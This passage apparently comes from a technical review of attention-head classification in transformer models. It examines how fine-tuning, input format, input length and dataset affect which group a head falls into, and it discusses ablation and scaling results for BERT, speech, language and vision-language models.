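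*Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (Tzach, Gross and colleagues, 2025) also connects heads with accuracy. Its clusters are sets of tokens that the model confuses in pretraining, and sets of output labels that a head can recognise in fine-tuning, rather than groups of heads. Tzach and colleagues fine-tuned a six-layer BERT to sort sentences into 64 categories, then let only one last-layer head at a time influence the answer. Each of the 12 heads recognised between 7 and 33 categories, about 20 on average. Categories that more heads recognised tended to have higher accuracy. The study did not compare the same heads before and after fine-tuning, so we do not know whether they specialised during fine-tuning or earlier.

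Park and colleagues tested the new heads by removing them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two models that had learned to reason by training on a larger model's answers. AIME and AMC are maths contests, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. Each set of removed heads contains about five to ten heads.

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
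| 1.5 billion | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5 billion | New in the circuit | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5 billion | Only in the original's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5 billion | Used for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7 billion | New in the circuit | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7 billion | Only in the original's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
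| 7 billion | Used for trivia questions | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Removing the new heads lowered all four of the smaller model's test scores, but three of the larger model's four scores rose. In the smaller model, removing heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit lowered the AMC and GPQA scores even more than removing the new ones. Chance also has a large effect on the scores. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so a score of 40% has a sampling error of about nine points.

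Scaling heads' outputs gave equally confusing results. Park and colleagues took heads that had joined the circuit early in GRPO training and scaled the outputs of the same heads in the original model. Multiplying the outputs by 1.3 raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56 to 60, but halving them instead raised it to 63. If the heads simply improved performance on MATH, halving their outputs should have lowered the score.

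The amount of change in the heads did not predict the gain either. Supervised fine-tuning added many more heads than GRPO, but it made the Qwen model worse overall, with more new errors than newly solved problems. GRPO on school maths problems raised the MATH score from 56 to about 67 within 200 steps. The image models' attention to the image also increased consistently without consistent improvement on detailed measures of ability.

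A model may be able to learn a task without changing its heads' patterns. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024) compares a pretrained language model fine-tuned on a psychological decision task with the same kind of network trained on it from scratch. In the network trained from scratch, accuracy depended on first-layer heads that attend to the numbers in the prompt, apparently a task-specific solution. The fine-tuned model depended on several heads in later layers, whose average attention maps showed nothing specific to the task. The researchers suspect that these heads had mostly developed in pretraining. If so, the heads that matter most after fine-tuning may have stayed in the same group throughout.

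To test directly whether the switches matter to a fine-tuned model, we could force each head that switched groups to use the pretrained model's attention map for the same input. For comparison, we would do the same to an equal number of heads that kept their group, chosen from the same layers. If accuracy fell much more when we changed the heads that had switched, the switches would matter to the fine-tuned model. In a second experiment, we would freeze the query and key matrices during fine-tuning, which prevents most changes to the attention maps. If the model learned the task just as well, it would not have needed the switches to learn it.

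## How group membership varies between datasets and inputs

Guan and colleagues write that each head of BERT-large has a consistent pattern across inputs, but they do not quantify this consistency. They formed their four groups using features from SQuAD alone, so some heads might fall into a different group with other text.

A head's group can differ between datasets because different inputs produce different attention maps even when the weights are fixed, or because models trained on different data have different weights. Many studies change both the inputs and the weights at once. To separate the two causes, we need to run each of two models on both datasets.

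Gopinath and Rodriguez tested all four when they measured how well two speech models support phoneme recognition. They pretrained one model on about 100 hours of Turkish and took another that had learned from 100 hours of English. For each combination, they trained a simple classifier on the model's output:

| | English recordings | Turkish recordings |
|---|---|---|
| English model | 71.5% | 49.3% |
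| Turkish model | 47.5% | 49.9% |

The Turkish model does much worse on Turkish than the English model does on English. Most of that gap comes from the recordings or their labels, because the English model does no better on Turkish than the Turkish model. (Gopinath and Rodriguez blame small errors in the Turkish phoneme boundaries.) The weights matter too, but mainly on English, where the Turkish model is 24 points behind.

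The comparison of attention heads covers only the English model on English and the Turkish model on Turkish. The Turkish model had more vertical heads, and its average diagonal score was −0.25, against −0.12 for the English model. The English recordings are longer, which could explain the gaps in the global and vertical scores and might also explain the gap in the diagonal score. A head that reaches a fixed number of frames covers a smaller fraction of a longer recording, which brings the diagonal score closer to zero.

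They also expected the Turkish model to link vowels to each other, because the vowel in a Turkish suffix has to match the word before it (*el* becomes *el-in*, but *pul* becomes *pul-un*). But they found no such difference, and phonemes in both languages mainly attended to other instances of the same phoneme. This result averages the 12 heads of the last layer, so it could hide a single head that specialises in vowels.

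Most other studies also fill only some of the four cells:

| Study | Combinations compared |
|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues, Pande and colleagues | Each fine-tuned BERT on its own task |
| Bian and colleagues | One pretrained BERT on eight tasks and random tokens, and fine-tuned models |
| Li and colleagues, Książek and colleagues | The same image model on different images |

### Differences between BERT's tasks

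Heterogeneous maps make up 32% of Kovaleva and colleagues' total on MRPC but 61% on QQP. Both tasks use pairs of sentences, so the number of sentences cannot explain the gap. QQP has about 100 times as much training data, which could have changed the weights more, and its inputs are questions from a website rather than sentences from the news. The network that classified the maps may also make different mistakes on the two tasks. Running each model on the other task's inputs would show how much of the gap comes from the text and how much from the weights.

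Pande and colleagues found that heads with many roles are most common in layers 5 to 9 on MRPC, QNLI and SST-2, but in earlier layers on QQP. Block heads appear in every layer on MRPC, but on QQP they are common in the first and last layers and absent from the middle ones. Other features are the same for all four tasks. For example, delimiter heads are frequent in every layer except the first, which has few or none.

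The threshold for assigning roles probably exaggerates some of the differences between tasks. The share of syntactic heads that are also local ranges from 42% to 89%, but the rank correlation between the syntactic and local scores varies much less, from 0.73 on SST-2 to 0.85 on MRPC. As with cluster boundaries, comparing scores is safer than counting heads.

### Why BERT's redundancy matrix hardly changes

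Bian and colleagues found that, with the weights fixed, BERT-base's redundancy matrix hardly depends on the input, even when the input is random tokens. Code models, by contrast, lost most of their recognisable patterns on random tokens. Correlations between BERT-base's matrices were somewhat higher for tasks of the same type: the two single-sentence tasks, the three similarity tasks and the three inference tasks. The similarity and inference tasks all use pairs of sentences, so the number of sentences cannot fully explain these differences.

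MRPC and QQP are both similarity tasks, and their matrices are very similar. The matrix also barely changed when Bian and colleagues fine-tuned the model. Because it changes little with either the text or the weights, we cannot use it to determine which of them causes the gap in Kovaleva and colleagues' results.

Individual heads can also change groups even when the correlation is high. Much of the variation in the matrix is between early, middle and late layers. Suppose these layers form three clusters, with heads 0.3 apart on average within a cluster and 0.8 apart between clusters, and individual pairs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a new dataset completely reshuffled this individual variation, the old and new matrices would still have a correlation of about 0.86. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the broad arrangement of layers is stable,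 but weak evidence that each head stays in its group.

### How input format changes a head's features

A head can change group even if it treats every token exactly as before. Suppose that one head always gives a [SEP] token 20 times as much weight as any other token. The table shows how three measures describe this head when only the format of the input changes:

| Input | Total attention to [SEP] | Most attention to one [SEP] | Delimiter score |
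|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, 21 tokens | 50% | 50% | 5.5 |
| Two sentences, 22 tokens | 67% | 33% | 5.0 |
| Two sentences, 182 tokens | 18% | 9% | 11.3 |

Guan and colleagues use the total in their distance feature. On this measure, the head looks vertical with short inputs and much closer to dense with long ones. On the delimiter score, Pande and colleagues' sieve bias score for [CLS] and [SEP], the head looks more vertical as inputs get longer, because the score compares attention with an even share, which shrinks as the input grows. Two researchers studying the same head on the same texts could therefore disagree about whether longer inputs make it more vertical.

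Kovaleva and colleagues saw the effect in the middle column. When an input contains several tokens of the same type, their measure uses the one that receives the most attention. They found higher weights on [SEP] for SST-2 than for any other task, which they attribute to SST-2 inputs having one [SEP] instead of two.

A group can also disappear because each input has too few sentences. Pande and colleagues found no block heads on SST-2, which follows from their definition. When the input is one sentence, the block sieve contains the whole input, so every head scores 1, far below the threshold of 3. The score can be slightly higher if the sieve leaves out the special tokens. The absence of block heads therefore does not show that any head works differently on SST-2. A fairer test would be to join two film reviews into one input, with [SEP] between them, and look for block maps in the same model.

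Input length also affects the distance feature, because its windows widen as the input gets longer. If a head attends five tokens back, that attention counts toward the nearest window in a 160-token input but the third-nearest in a 32-token input. The head therefore looks less local in short texts, even though it attends the same distance back.

A dataset's punctuation can affect a head's group because the distance feature treats commas and full stops, but not question marks, as special tokens. If a head attends to the mark that ends a sentence, its attention counts as special on MRPC's news sentences. On QQP's questions, the same attention counts towards the distance windows, so the head may look dense. Adding a feature for question marks would fix this case, but a new dataset could contain other marks, such as the brackets and semicolons in code.

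### The same language model on different texts

Some heads change label between samples of the same kind of text, even when the weights are unchanged. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles by rule, using each head's average attention from the position where the model makes its prediction. Between samples, 13% to 23% of heads switch roles. As with fine-tuning, a difference between two datasets means little unless it exceeds this baseline. The baseline is probably lower for methods that average over the whole attention map rather than one row.

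These labels also depend on input length. A head with no dominant pattern is labeled diffuse if its entropy is at least 3 bits, the entropy of attention spread evenly over eight tokens. With fewer than eight tokens to attend to, no head can be labeled diffuse.

A clearer example of dependence on the text is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. According to *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), this head is active on GitHub data but dormant on Wikipedia, where it mostly attends to the first token. Zeroing its output substantially worsens the model's predictions on GitHub data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recount that removing a dormant head makes no difference on Wikipedia. Someone who clustered the heads on Wikipedia text would classify this one as a sink and might prune it, damaging the model's ability to write code. The removal experiment covered only three heads, so it does not show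 how common such heads are.

Similar cases occur in models that process video. *HybridKV* (2026) describes a head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that puts over 95% of its attention on the top 5% of tokens for VATEX, a set of captioned videos, but less than 75% for NextQA, a set of questions about videos. This is also a selected example, and the inputs may differ in length as well as content.

Input length and content both seem to matter. *FlexPrefill* (2025) finds that attention in Llama-3.1-8B is sparser for longer inputs, meaning that a smaller share of the map holds most of the weight. *SampleAttention* (2024) finds noticeable differences within the same head even between texts of similar length.

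Many of these differences concern which tokens a head attends to, not the general shape of its map. In Llama-3-8B, *MInference 1.0* (2024) selected the 4,096 columns with the most attention in a map for a prompt of about 128,000 tokens. These columns, about 3% of the total, held 96.8% of the attention. For another prompt of the same length, columns in the same positions held only 83.7%. Attention is concentrated for both prompts, but some of the columns that receive it differ. A feature that measures concentration would barely reflect this difference, but a cell-by-cell comparison of the two maps would show it.

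### Fixed patterns and patterns that follow the image

Li and colleagues call the diagonal and horizontal patterns of vision transformers content-agnostic because they mostly stay the same from image to image. They call the vertical and block patterns content-relevant because these move with the objects. A vertical head can therefore stay in its group while its stripes move from a cat's face in one image to a bird's wings in another.

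A head whose attention depends on the image's content can help the model on one image and hurt it on another. In a picture of someone wearing sunglasses and a jersey, head 9 of the last layer has [CLS] attending to the face, and removing that head lowers the probability of the correct answer, "sunglasses". In a picture of an overskirt, [CLS] attends to a fence in the background in the same head, and removing the head raises the probability of the correct answer. Averaging over many images could hide both effects.

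Li and colleagues also found that a head's effect on its own layer's output varies more between images in higher layers, which fits the division into fixed and content-following heads. However, a head's attention map can vary while its function stays the same. For example, a head that always attends to the most distinctive object follows a single rule, but its map differs for every image.

Książek and colleagues compared clusters of DINOv2 heads on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images in 100 categories. The broad division between early and late layers appeared on both datasets, but the assignments of individual heads varied slightly. With two clusters in the larger model, the late cluster included a few heads from the seventh to ninth layers on ImageNet, but none from the first ten layers on CIFAR-100.

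With three clusters, the difference was larger. The third cluster on CIFAR-100 consisted of heads from the last three layers, but on ImageNet its heads were scattered throughout the model. Książek and colleagues conclude that only the general structure carries over between datasets, not the fine assignments. We cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the datasets, because there is no test of how much the clusters vary between two samples of ImageNet, and three may be an unstable number of clusters for this model.

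### Heads used for every image and heads used for some

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, studied which heads carry information from an image to the model's written answer. They showed ten models pictures with one main object and asked what it was. Removing one head at a time revealed little, because other heads could compensate. They therefore blocked the flow of image information through many different sets of heads and fitted a linear model to the results for each picture:

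$$\hat\pi(x) = \sum_h \theta_h x_h + b$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and $\hat\pi$ is the predicted score of the correct answer, on a scale where 0 is the score with all heads blocked and 1 is the score with none blocked. The coefficient $\theta_h$ estimates how much head $h$ contributes to the score. These simple models explained at least 77% of the variation in the score on average, so adding up separate contributions is a reasonable approximation.

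Some heads were important for most pictures and others for only a few. Which heads were important depended on what the object was. Pictures of the same kind of object relied on similar heads even when its size and position differed, and related objects, such as different animals, also tended to share heads. Style mattered little, since photographs, sketches and clip art gave similar results in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The wording of the question also mattered little, since the coefficients for ten versions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91. However, all ten versions asked for the main object, so a different task might use other heads.

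These categories describe how much a head contributes, not the shape of its attention map. A head that matters for every picture could have a fixed attention pattern or one that follows the object. The amount of attention a head gave to the image did not predict its contribution. In the LLaVA models, some early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing to the answer.
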